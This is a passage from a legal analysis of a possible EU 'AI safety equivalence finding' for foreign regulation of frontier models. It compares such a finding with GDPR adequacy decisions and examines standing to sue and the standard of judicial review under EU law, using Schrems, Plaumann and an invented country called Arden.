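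If the developer breaks the designated federal rule, it also breaks California law, so the state can act even when federal officials do not. An adequacy decision gives the EU no such power. An American company that breaks its promises under the Data Privacy Framework answers to American authorities, and the EU's main recourse is to suspend or withdraw the whole decision. An AI safety equivalence finding written on the Californian model would let the EU act against a company without ending the arrangement, although the EU would find it much harder than California would to enforce American rules against American companies.

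### Certifying whole countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) looked at international bodies that monitor whole jurisdictions in aviation, shipping and finance, and suggested that a similar approach might work for AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues developed the idea into a design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which remains the fullest proposal of its kind. Under their scheme, called jurisdictional certification, a new International AI Organization would certify countries, leaving companies and their models to national regulators. The scheme would cover only civilian AI.

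To earn a certificate, a country would have to put agreed minimum standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The second requirement follows the practice of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, which assesses countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their statutes. Trager and his co-authors sketch three kinds of licence as one possible set of standards. Developers would need one to build and release any model above a certain size, such as 10^24 training operations. Companies that train such models would need another, which would depend on their security and their record. Large data centres would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

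Participating states would enforce the rules, because the organisation would have no power to punish anyone. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This resembles aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can keep a failing country's airlines out of the United States. Cleverly, the proposal might also require a country to adopt these trade bans in order to be certified. Normally each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but this requirement would make enforcement the default, so states would have to organise to stop it.

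Trager and colleagues admit several weaknesses in their plan. If a large market left the agreement, others might follow and its stronger form could unravel. Border controls built for physical goods work badly on software. The great powers also have different interests in AI regulation, and some might use inspections to learn what a rival's companies can do. The plan therefore leaves supervision of leading developers to their home governments. That protects trade secrets, but the certifier would often have to judge a regulator's work without seeing all of it.

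The report suggests that states unwilling to share what they know with an international body could assess other countries themselves, as the Federal Aviation Administration does, but warns that this could make the common certificate less valuable. An AI safety equivalence finding by the EU would be such an assessment, and it would need no new organisation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter post by Trager, Kreps and Harack, accepts that even the full scheme might have to begin with a few major players.

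Nobody has created the organisation. Later work has mostly concerned the groundwork, including the proposals in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* for governments to accept each other's certifications. Qiao and colleagues count mutual recognition of certification among their measures of a country's readiness. They also want countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. Recognition would be risky without this coordination, because a certificate shows little if nobody outside the laboratory that issued it can examine its methods.

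There are also few regimes to recognise. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on the results. On these figures, none of the other 19 could pass a test based on Article 55.

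A finding about most of those countries would save little work anyway, because the leading developers are elsewhere. The realistic candidates are the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, and China. The GDPR lets the Commission make an adequacy finding for a territory or sector within a country, and a similar clause in AI law could allow a finding about California alone.

### Data leaves, but risk arrives

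An adequacy decision exempts transfers to one country from the GDPR's general ban on sending personal data abroad. The people at risk are those whose data is sent there, and they can usually show a connection to the transfer, as Schrems could through his Facebook account.

An AI safety equivalence finding would concern models coming into the EU. The AI Act lets a foreign company offer its model there if it does the work that Article 55 requires, and a finding would excuse it from some of that work. The people at risk might have no connection with the company and might never have used its model or heard of it. Trager and colleagues point out that somebody could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one country and release it in another.

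Refusing a finding would also have a different effect for AI than it has for data. When the Commission refuses to find a country adequate, the ban on transfers stays in place and Europeans' data stays under European law, with exceptions for contracts and similar cases. If the Commission refused to find a country's AI oversight equivalent, it would keep its own checks on models that companies offer in the EU. The refusal would not affect a model that a developer kept off the European market, though a criminal could use that model against Europeans just as well.

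This gives supporters of AI equivalence findings an argument that has little force for data adequacy. If the prospect of a finding persuaded a foreign government to supervise every powerful model built on its territory, Europeans could end up safer than their own law can make them. The counterargument is that two regulators who examine the same model separately may catch different faults, but once one relies on the other, a single mistake is enough for a fault to be missed. Which effect is larger depends on how good the foreign regulator is and whether it would have improved without the prospect of a finding.

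It also depends on how far developers can vary their safety work between markets. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Data protection rules, by contrast, made companies rebuild their systems, and few saw any point in running a second, weaker version. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU Code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market costs too much, so companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide.

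If Iradukunda is right, a finding would mostly spare companies repeated paperwork, at least while they kept following the Code. If Christoph is right, a company could respond by dropping its European documentation and risk assessments and relying on what its home government required. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually force changes to the model itself. Those are the models a finding would cover, so the two positions are closer on this subject than they appear.

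### Product safety or fundamental rights

Lawyers disagree about what kind of law the AI Act is. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe it as a hybrid of two EU traditions, product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They attribute the difficulties to technology developing faster than law, to how lawmakers frame a technology, and to institutions' tendency to stick with familiar practices.

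In practice, product safety law accepts that some danger will remain in any product and requires the manufacturer to reduce it to a tolerable level. Under a rights approach, the authorities must justify each intrusion on a person and may never infringe the essence of the right.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) places the Act in the product safety tradition. Providers of high-risk systems must identify risks and apply controls, then accept whatever "residual risk" they judge acceptable, an approach the post calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Only a narrow group of organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

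The Act's definition of a serious incident does, however, include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, alongside deaths and damage to infrastructure. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examined the draft, found that the danger to Charter rights was an essential criterion for deciding how strictly to regulate a system, but also that the draft consistently treated those rights as "public interests" alongside health and safety. This treatment concedes a lot, because it lets an authority trade a right against other public interests even though the right belongs to a person who may object.

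It is not yet settled how the EU AI Act will protect fundamental rights in practice. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists among its open questions whether all Charter rights will receive equal protection, and what role the authorities that police products will have in identifying breaches. The Act also lets people complain about AI systems, though a complaint to a regulator is quite different from a court case about an equivalence finding.

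Most of this debate concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the product-safety reading is the stronger one, even though these models carry no safety mark and are not certified. Their developers estimate a risk, reduce it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An equivalence clause modelled on that process would lead officials to ask whether a foreign regulator requires similar steps of developers, but would give them no obvious reason to ask whether the outcome is tolerable for any particular person in Europe.

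The Commission must respect the Charter whatever law it applies, so it cannot ignore fundamental rights entirely. The Omnibus shows that these rights can weigh both for and against AI rules. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a recital defends the ban by citing the victims' rights to dignity and privacy. The same recital treats the ban as an interference with companies' freedom to conduct a business, but a proportionate one. A company that objected to strict AI safety rules could invoke that freedom directly, while people who thought the rules too weak would have to build their case from the rights to life and health.

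### How legislators can lower the standard

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. The legislators postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said they did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance would cost much more than expected.

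They also permanently softened the duty in Article 4, which originally required companies to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The legislature replaced the verb "ensure" within eight months of the proposal. In Schrems I, the Court had based much of its reasoning on the same word in the data protection directive.

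The amendments both loosened and tightened the law. The ban on sexual images is new, and the European Union's regulation states that its simplifications should not reduce the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendments did not change the definition of systemic risk, and no recital mentions a change to the duties in Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the law as a set of targeted amendments. The Omnibus has therefore not lowered the standard for catastrophic risk, but it shows how quickly the same procedure could do so.

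This would matter most to an equivalence finding when a foreign regime fell short. Suppose the EU had recognised American oversight as equivalent and the United States then stopped requiring outside evaluation of new models. The Commission could withdraw the finding. It could also propose weakening the corresponding duty in EU law. If the Parliament and the Council agreed, the American regime would be equivalent again without having improved. After Schrems II, the EU could not have restored Privacy Shield by amending the GDPR, because the Court had found the arrangement incompatible with the Charter.

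Article 114 TFEU contains a modest safeguard. Its third paragraph requires the Commission to base its internal market proposals on health and safety on a high level of protection, and the Parliament and the Council must "seek to achieve" the same objective. A law that abandoned oversight of dangerous models might be open to challenge on this ground. But "high" leaves legislators wide discretion, and the paragraph sets no requirements as specific as those in Article 8 of the Charter, such as an independent authority.

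The Code is even easier to change because revising it requires no legislation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, a procedure in which representatives of the member states vote. The reason given in the recital is that codes have "limited legal effect". Developers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate, so revising the list of named risks or loosening the rule on outside evaluators could change what counts as equivalent without a vote in the Parliament or the Council.

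## Who can bring a finding before a court

Judges cannot open a case on their own. If the Commission keeps relying on a foreign regime that has stopped working, its finding stays in force until someone with standing, the legal entitlement to bring a case, brings it before a court. An ordinary Facebook user brought an adequacy decision before a court this way. The same person would find it far harder to bring a finding about AI safety, mainly because the AI Act puts the Commission, not national regulators, in charge of the most capable models.

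### From the Irish regulator to Luxembourg

Schrems had used Facebook since 2008. Like every user living in the EU, he had a contract with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. On 25 June 2013, he asked the Irish data protection regulator to prohibit the subsidiary from transferring his data to the United States.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems I, the regulator rejected the complaint as unfounded for two reasons. It saw no evidence that the US National Security Agency had accessed Schrems's own data, and it thought the Commission's Safe Harbor decision had already settled the matter by finding American protection adequate.

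Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. The court accepted that the surveillance served necessary aims but found a "significant over-reach" by the American agencies. Under Irish constitutional law alone, it would have held that the regulator should have investigated. Because EU law governed the case, it asked the Court of Justice in July 2014 whether the Commission's finding absolutely bound the regulator, or whether the regulator could or must investigate for itself.

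Neither question was about whether Safe Harbor was valid, and Schrems had not formally contested its validity, but the High Court remarked that this was the real issue in his case. The Court of Justice agreed, examined the Safe Harbor decision and struck it down on 6 October 2015, just over two years and three months after the complaint.

The Court also held that a national regulator must examine the complaint "with all due diligence", even though the Commission's finding binds it.

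If the regulator rejects the complaint, the complainant must be able to challenge the rejection in a national court. The Court of Justice derived this requirement partly from the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. If the regulator agrees with the complainant, it must be able to go to court, and national legislators must provide a procedure for this. Schrems II began this way, when the Irish regulator came to share some of Schrems's doubts and brought a case in the High Court against both him and Facebook.

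A national court can decide that a Commission finding is valid and dismiss the challenge, but it cannot declare the finding invalid. Otherwise the same transfer could be lawful from Munich and unlawful from Vienna. When national judges think an objection is well founded, they must pause the case and refer the question to the Court of Justice, even if they raised the objection themselves. The Commission cannot block this process, but a complainant must first persuade a national judge.

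Schrems did not have to show that anyone had looked at his data. The Court opened the complaint route to anyone whose data "has been or could be transferred" to the country in question. The Commission had reported that web companies in Safe Harbor had hundreds of millions of clients in Europe, but the size of this group did not count against Schrems. The Court added that an interference with private life does not depend on whether the information is sensitive or whether the person suffered adverse consequences.

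The GDPR now sets out this route in more detail. Article 77 gives people the right to complain to a data protection authority about the processing of their own data, including in the country where they live or work. Article 78 lets them take the authority to court over a binding decision that concerns them, or if it does not update them on their complaint within three months. Article 79 allows them to sue the company directly. Article 58(5) requires member states to give the authorities access to the courts.

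Under Article 80, a person can authorise a non-profit body active in data protection to complain and sue on their behalf. Member states may also let such bodies act without authorisation. noyb, the group that Schrems later founded, specialises in these cases.

A challenge through a national court has no fixed deadline. Safe Harbor was almost 13 years old when Schrems complained about it, and the Court of Justice took account of what had happened since its adoption. This route can therefore be used when a foreign regime was sound when the Commission approved it but deteriorated later.

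### Suing the Commission directly

The other route is an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU, which normally has to start within two months of the act's publication. The member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can sue without showing that the act affects them. Private applicants have to fit one of three descriptions:

- the act is addressed to them
- the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them
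- the act is a "regulatory act" that concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures

An act concerns someone directly if it changes their legal position by itself and leaves no real choice to whoever applies it. Individual concern is much harder to show. The test comes from Plaumann, a 1963 case about a German importer of clementines. The Court held that an act must affect applicants because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them", or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The company's challenge failed because anybody could start importing clementines.

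*Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market* (Burelli, 2026) shows how strictly the General Court still applies this test to large companies. An EU agency had set a temporary price limit of €15,000 per megawatt-hour on platforms where grid operators buy electricity to keep the network in balance. Two suppliers, RWE and Uniper, objected that the limit devalued their investments. In June 2025, the General Court held that the limit affected them in the same way as every other present or future supplier, so they were not individually concerned.

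The Treaty of Lisbon added the exception for regulatory acts, which are acts of general application that are not legislation. RWE and Uniper could have used it, because the price limit was such an act and concerned them directly. But they went to the agency's internal appeal board instead, and the deadline had passed by the time they asked the General Court to annul the original decision. A neighbourhood association is likely to be no better at choosing the right procedure than two energy companies with specialist lawyers.

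In another case in 2025, brought by the company Nicoventures Trading, the Court of Justice kept the Plaumann formula although its adviser had proposed a radical revision. However, it overturned the General Court and found that Nicoventures had standing. Burelli takes this as a sign that the Court of Justice is becoming more flexible. That may be so, but one company's success is weak evidence of how the Court would treat members of the public.

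The most relevant precedent for catastrophic risk is a climate change case, *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021). The applicants were 36 people from farming and tourism families in Germany, France, Italy, Portugal, Romania, Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young indigenous Sami from Sweden. They asked the EU courts to annul parts of three 2018 climate laws, which aimed to cut emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. They wanted a cut of at least 50% to 60%.

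The families said they had been harmed in different ways, some by drought and others by floods, heatwaves or melting snow. They also argued that fundamental rights belong to individuals, so an act that interferes with someone's right to property or to pursue an occupation concerns that person individually, however many others hold the same right.

The General Court rejected this in 2019. It accepted that climate change was likely to affect every individual "one way or another", but held that differences in how it affected them did not give anyone standing against a general measure. It said any other approach would give everyone standing ("locus standi for all"). The exception for regulatory acts did not apply, because the climate laws were legislation. The families also argued, as ClientEarth's *The General Court of the EU rejects the People Climate Case* describes, that such a narrow test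 violated their right to effective judicial protection under Article 47, but the court rejected this argument too. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in March 2021, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that the action brought by families* (2021).

The result is rather perverse, since the more people an act endangers, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. A serious counterargument is that the treaty's drafters included the words "individual concern" for a reason, and that if anyone could sue over any general measure, unelected judges would end up reopening much of what the Parliament and the Council had agreed. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* looks for a middle position and contrasts the Luxembourg case law with that of the European Court of Human Rights.

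Schrems would probably have failed the Plaumann test as well, since nothing distinguished him from other Facebook users. He won because data protection law required a regulator to examine his complaint and allowed a national court to refer his objection to the Court of Justice. Latombe sued directly and lost, but the General Court did not decide whether he had standing.

### Who may complain about a general-purpose model

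Under the current text of Article 85 of the AI Act, given in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. The complainant needs no specific interest in the matter, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded*. However, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, whereas the old data protection directive required regulators to hear each person's claim and tell them the outcome.

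Members of the public don't have even this when the duties are those of model developers. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce those duties, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, an online form for the public, excludes complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties.

A user can complain to the AI Office about some finished products. If one company developed both a chatbot and its underlying model, the July 2026 amendments generally put the chatbot under the AI Office's supervision, and the complaint form covers it. But the complaint must concern the rules for AI systems, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, so it cannot be about whether the company tested the model for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

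Article 89 reserves complaints about models for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on them. They must give reasons for their allegations and explain why they qualify as downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Many will hesitate to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a company would be accusing, under its own name, a supplier it depends on. It adds that the supplier can read the file and that the Commission keeps it for ten years after closing the case.

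A model developer's employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can also report it anonymously to the AI Office through a tool that Pingen (2026) describes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Office to investigate, as the European Commission's *Recital 162* confirms.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Union's implementing rules, at least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert. According to the Article 90 text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" then use its powers, so even the official experts cannot make it investigate.

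Anyone can write to the AI Office or a member of the panel, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot give them binding orders. None of these routes leads to a court. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems adversely affect. That may be true for someone who was refused a loan by a bank's algorithm, but it is much less convincing for someone whose only complaint is that a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

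The central role of the AI Office also removes the ordinary route by which Schrems got to court. When a national regulator rejects a data protection complaint, a national court can review the rejection and ask the Court of Justice whether the underlying finding is valid. If the AI Office decides not to act against a model developer, no national court can review that decision, because only the EU courts can review what an EU institution does. A member of the public would then have to sue under Article 263 and meet the Plaumann test. There were still good practical reasons to supervise models centrally, since few of the 27 member states could find enough people able to evaluate one.

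### An invented example: Arden stops testing

Suppose the EU adds a clause to the AI Act allowing the Commission to recognise foreign oversight of catastrophic AI risk. The clause does not mention complaints or lawsuits. The Commission recognises an imaginary country, Arden, whose law requires an independent agency to test powerful models before release. Arden's developers can then offer their models in the EU without doing the evaluations required by Article 55. Three years later, Arden abolishes its tests. The Commission, which is negotiating a trade agreement with Arden, keeps the finding in force, and an Arden company releases an untested model across Europe.

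A resident of Lyon cannot use the AI Office's complaint form, because her objection concerns Article 55. If she complains to a French regulator, it will reply that the Commission is responsible for models. The regulator could ask the AI Office to investigate, but the Act gives her no right to insist on this.

She is also too late to sue the Commission over the original finding, and she would have struggled even if she had sued within two months. A Commission finding would not be legislation, so unlike the families in Carvalho, she could try the exception for regulatory acts, which does not require individual concern. But she would still have to show direct concern, and the finding changes the legal duties of Arden's developers, not hers. The danger to her depends on a developer choosing to skip its tests and, in most scenarios, on a third person misusing the model.

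A similar objection arises for data. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025) that the Data Privacy Framework permits transfers without requiring them, so the finding affects a person only if a company chooses to transfer their data. If the Court of Justice accepted that argument even though someone sends the person's data abroad, it would be hard to see how a Lyon resident could successfully challenge a finding about AI.

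Her better chance is to sue the developer in a French court, where judges can order urgent measures to prevent imminent harm. If the developer replied that the finding excused it from testing, she could argue that the finding was invalid, and the judge could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. But she would first need a claim that French law recognises, and it would be hard to show that harm is imminent when experts can't say when it might happen. She could sue for compensation after a disaster, but that offers little protection against catastrophic risk.

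**A campaign group** has the same problem with direct concern, and the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 80 of the GDPR that would let it complain on the resident's behalf. It could partly get around this by building a small chatbot on the Arden model and complaining as a downstream provider, though the AI Office might object to such an obvious workaround. Even if the Office accepted the complaint, Article 89 of the AI Act does not oblige it to investigate or to issue a decision that the group could challenge in court.

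Consumer law may offer more. The EU's directive on representative actions lets approved bodies ask national courts to stop a company from breaking certain laws when the breach harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. The clause that added the AI Act to those laws has applied since 27 July 2026, under the EU's Digital Omnibus. A French consumer association could therefore ask a court to stop sales of the untested model, and the developer would have to rely on the finding in its defence. That would create the kind of national dispute that Schrems had.

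This is the most promising route for the public in the example, but it could fail. The group would have to be an approved body, and most organisations that work on AI safety are not consumer associations. The developer would also argue that only the Commission can enforce Article 55. No reported case settles whether the Commission's enforcement role prevents a consumer body from suing, and judges could reasonably decide either way.

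**A rival developer** that pays for full testing in Paris has a much better claim. In cases about state aid and mergers, the EU courts have accepted that a decision can individually concern a competitor if it substantially affects the competitor's market position. RWE and Uniper failed to show this partly because the price limit gave none of their competitors an advantage. The finding on Arden would give the French company's competitors an obvious advantage. In 2018, the Court of Justice also let an Italian Montessori school use the exception for regulatory acts to challenge a Commission decision that let its church-run competitors keep tax advantages.

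But the rival would need to act within two months, when Arden was still testing its models. Since a 1994 case brought by the German textile company TWD, an applicant who clearly could have sued in Luxembourg but missed the deadline usually cannot challenge the same act later through a national court. It is uncertain how that rule would apply to a fault that appeared only after the deadline. Because the resident's standing in Luxembourg was always doubtful, the rule would not block her if she found a suitable dispute.

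The rival may not want to sue, because it would save more money by persuading the EU to drop the evaluations for everyone. A lawsuit that reminds judges how important the evaluations are would not help with that.

**A member state** can sue without showing any stake in the finding, but must still meet the two-month limit. Once Arden had abolished its tests, France could instead use Article 265 TFEU, which covers an institution's unlawful failure to act. It would first have to call on the Commission to withdraw the finding and then wait two months. If the Commission refused in a reasoned letter, France would probably challenge the refusal. Either way, France would have to show that the Commission had a duty to withdraw the finding, so the case would depend on whether the new clause used "shall" or "may".

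A member state would also have to want to sue. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's discussion, Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals recalls a "very proactive coalition" of member states that intervened to defend the American data findings. A government hoping to sell cars to Arden might well intervene on the Commission's side.

**The European Parliament** has the same rights in court as a member state. In 2006, at its request, the Court of Justice annulled a narrower adequacy finding about airline passenger data sent to US customs. The reason was that the data protection directive did not cover processing for public security, so the Court did not rule on the Parliament's privacy arguments.

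The Parliament might be able to stop the Arden finding before it took effect. If the clause classed findings as delegated acts, as the Act now does for some of the Commission's other powers, either the Parliament or the Council could block one within three months, or six with an extension. Adequacy decisions are implementing acts, over which the Parliament has no veto. Under the Act's present rules on delegated acts, the Parliament could also revoke the Commission's power later, but acts already in force would survive, so the Arden finding would stand even if Arden had since changed its law.

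### Who can challenge a strict decision

If the Commission rightly withdraws the finding as soon as Arden abolishes its tests, Arden's developers must immediately carry out the Article 55 evaluations for their models in the EU. The withdrawal is not legislation, and it changes their legal duties without any further decision by anyone, so they could probably sue within two months under the exception for regulatory acts. They could also ask the General Court to suspend the withdrawal until it gives judgment.

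Model developers could also rely on a Charter right, the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. If they ignored the withdrawal, the Commission could fine them under Article 101 of the AI Act, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company could then contest the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

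The July 2026 amendments follow the same pattern for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The new articles guarantee companies the rights of defence and access to the file. A complaint from the public can prompt an investigation, but the articles give the complainant no say in it and no right to challenge a decision to close the case.

Developers could challenge a strict decision in court, but the people endangered by a lax one mostly could not. This could influence the Commission even before anyone sues. Officials who expect a lawsuit if they withdraw a finding, but not if they keep it, have a reason to keep it when the evidence is mixed. This prediction is untested because there has been no AI safety equivalence finding, but lawyers who advise public bodies do ask who is likely to sue.

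The imbalance partly reflects how public law works. An authority that fines a company or takes away a permission acts against an identifiable party, and that party should clearly be able to go to court. But developers who challenged a well-reasoned withdrawal would quite likely lose. The freedom to conduct a business is among the weaker Charter rights, and in Sky Österreich (2013) the Court of Justice accepted that public authorities may limit it in a broad range of ways.

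The imbalance is not inevitable, however. In data protection, companies could also challenge strict decisions, but anyone whose data might be transferred abroad could challenge lenient ones. The legislators could have given the public a similar route in the AI Act but chose not to.

Rival developers might bring some challenges on the public's behalf. A company that has spent heavily on testing dislikes being undercut, and it has the money and technical knowledge to show that a foreign regulator has stopped doing its job. But rivals can be relied on only when a challenge serves their commercial interests. Few companies build models at this level, and if most of them had operations in Arden, those best placed to challenge the finding would also benefit from it.

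## How closely judges examine a finding

Someone who challenges a finding in court still has to persuade the judges to examine it closely. EU judges review adequacy decisions strictly, checking for themselves whether the legal test is met. They apply the more lenient manifest-error review to most decisions about scientific risk, such as whether a weedkiller is safe. An AI safety equivalence finding would share some features with both kinds of decision.

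### Why adequacy decisions get strict review

In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the Schrems I judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission has less discretion in deciding whether a country protects data adequately, and that judges should review its decision strictly. The Court gave two reasons in a single paragraph. Data protection plays an important role in safeguarding private life, and transfers to a country without adequate protection could infringe the rights of a large number of people.

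The Court cited Digital Rights Ireland (2014), a case about storing phone and internet records. It had held there that the legislature's discretion depends on the area of law, the nature of the right, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. This list came largely from S. and Marper (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against British police for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had never been convicted. In Digital Rights Ireland, the judges readily chose strict review because the law affected practically the entire European population.

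When the Court applied this reasoning to Safe Harbor, it changed one element. In 2014 it had relied on the "extent and seriousness of the interference", but in 2015 it relied on the number of people whose rights were "liable to be infringed". An adequacy decision doesn't itself put anyone under surveillance, and nobody could say whose data a foreign agency would read. The Court therefore accepted that a possible infringement can justify strict review if enough people are at risk.

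On numbers alone, catastrophic AI risk has a stronger claim to close review than data transfers do. An engineered pandemic could threaten the lives of everyone in the EU, including people who have never been online, and death is a more serious harm than having one's messages read. But the Court was counting people whose fundamental rights were at risk, so a claimant would first have to show that a bad finding about AI threatens a right, and not only the general interest in safety.

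The probability of harm also matters. Companies sent data to the United States every day under Safe Harbor, whereas most AI models, even badly tested ones, will never contribute to a catastrophe. Judges might still decide that a small chance of mass death deserves strict review, but they have seldom reasoned that way about other dangers to large populations, such as antibiotic resistance.

### What manifest-error review still catches

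Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. The Council banned the additive anyway, and Pfizer sued.

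The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). It held that judges may not replace the institutions' assessment of complex scientific facts with their own. Experts can estimate a risk, but deciding how much of it society should accept is a political task for which a scientific committee has no democratic mandate. The Council could also rely on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists have established how real it is.

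However, the court limited this discretion. The institutions could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed from independent and highly qualified experts. If they rejected the experts' advice, they had to give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The judges spent several hundred paragraphs checking whether the Council had met these requirements.

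In 1991, the Court of Justice held that procedure matters more when an authority has wide discretion. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The Court annulled the refusal, partly because the group lacked expertise in the relevant sciences. It required the Commission to examine all relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. In Tetra Laval (2005), a merger case, the Court added that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

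Judges have struck down scientific decisions on such grounds. In Artegodan, decided two months after Pfizer, the same court annulled Commission decisions that took certain slimming drugs off the market. Medical opinion had changed, but there were no new data about the drugs. The Court of Justice later upheld the result on other grounds. In 2022, the General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, because the expert committee had used the wrong particle density to calculate how far the powder had overloaded the lungs of laboratory rats. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

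The companies in these cases all challenged decisions they considered too strict. A challenge to a lax AI safety finding would be more like Sweden's challenge to the Commission's 2003 approval of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. The General Court annulled the approval in 2007. The Commission's file contained no assessment of the research on a possible link with Parkinson's disease, and a field study had found a worker exposed to more paraquat than the EU's acceptable level. The court held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety should normally lead to refusal, even if the science remains uncertain.

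The law helped Sweden, because a company had to show that its pesticide was safe to get it approved. Campaigners against glyphosate did less well in Blaise (2019). French prosecutors had charged them with damaging containers of weedkiller, and they argued in defence that the EU's pesticide regulation breached the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice looked only for a manifest error and found none. But it said that authorities must consider the most reliable and recent research and must not automatically give most weight to the manufacturer's own studies. That would be a useful rule for AI, since developers produce much of the evidence about their own models.

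Manifest-error review is therefore a real check on how an authority reaches its decision. Its main weakness is that the authority still chooses how much risk is acceptable. For pesticides, the EU had set an exposure limit that judges could compare with the evidence. The AI Act and its Code of Practice set no such limit for the most capable models.

### What strict review looked like in Latombe

The General Court applied the strict standard to the Data Privacy Framework in the General Court of the European Union's *Latombe / Kommission* (2025). Ireland and the United States supported the Commission. Latombe had begun with five pleas, but at the hearing he dropped one about the EU's language rules. He maintained the other four:

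- the Data Protection Review Court was not an independent tribunal previously established by law, as Article 47 of the Charter requires
- bulk collection of Europeans' data by American agencies breached Articles 7 and 8
- the framework gave people no general right to refuse decisions made entirely by computer
- its rules on data security had gaps

The judges rejected all four and ordered him to pay the Commission's costs.

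The judges ruled on the merits without deciding whether Latombe had standing. The Commission had argued that he did not, but EU courts can skip this question when a case would fail anyway and doing so serves the sound administration of justice. Before annulling an act, however, they must decide that the case is admissible.

**The Data Protection Review Court** has at least six judges. The US Attorney General appoints them for renewable four-year terms and can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. They cannot have worked for the executive in the two years before their appointment. Three judges hear each case, with a special advocate to make sure they consider the complainant's interests, and their decision binds the intelligence agencies. The General Court found that the new court remedied two faults of the old Ombudsperson, who had no protection against dismissal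 and could not bind the agencies.

Latombe also objected that the Attorney General had created the body by regulation, without an act of Congress. The judges acknowledged that the words "established by law" are meant to stop the executive from organising the courts as it likes, but held that essential equivalence depends on the guarantees of independence, whatever legal form they take. This is probably the weakest part of the judgment, because an Attorney General can repeal a regulation much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. The General Court answered that the regulation binds the executive for as long as it remains in force.

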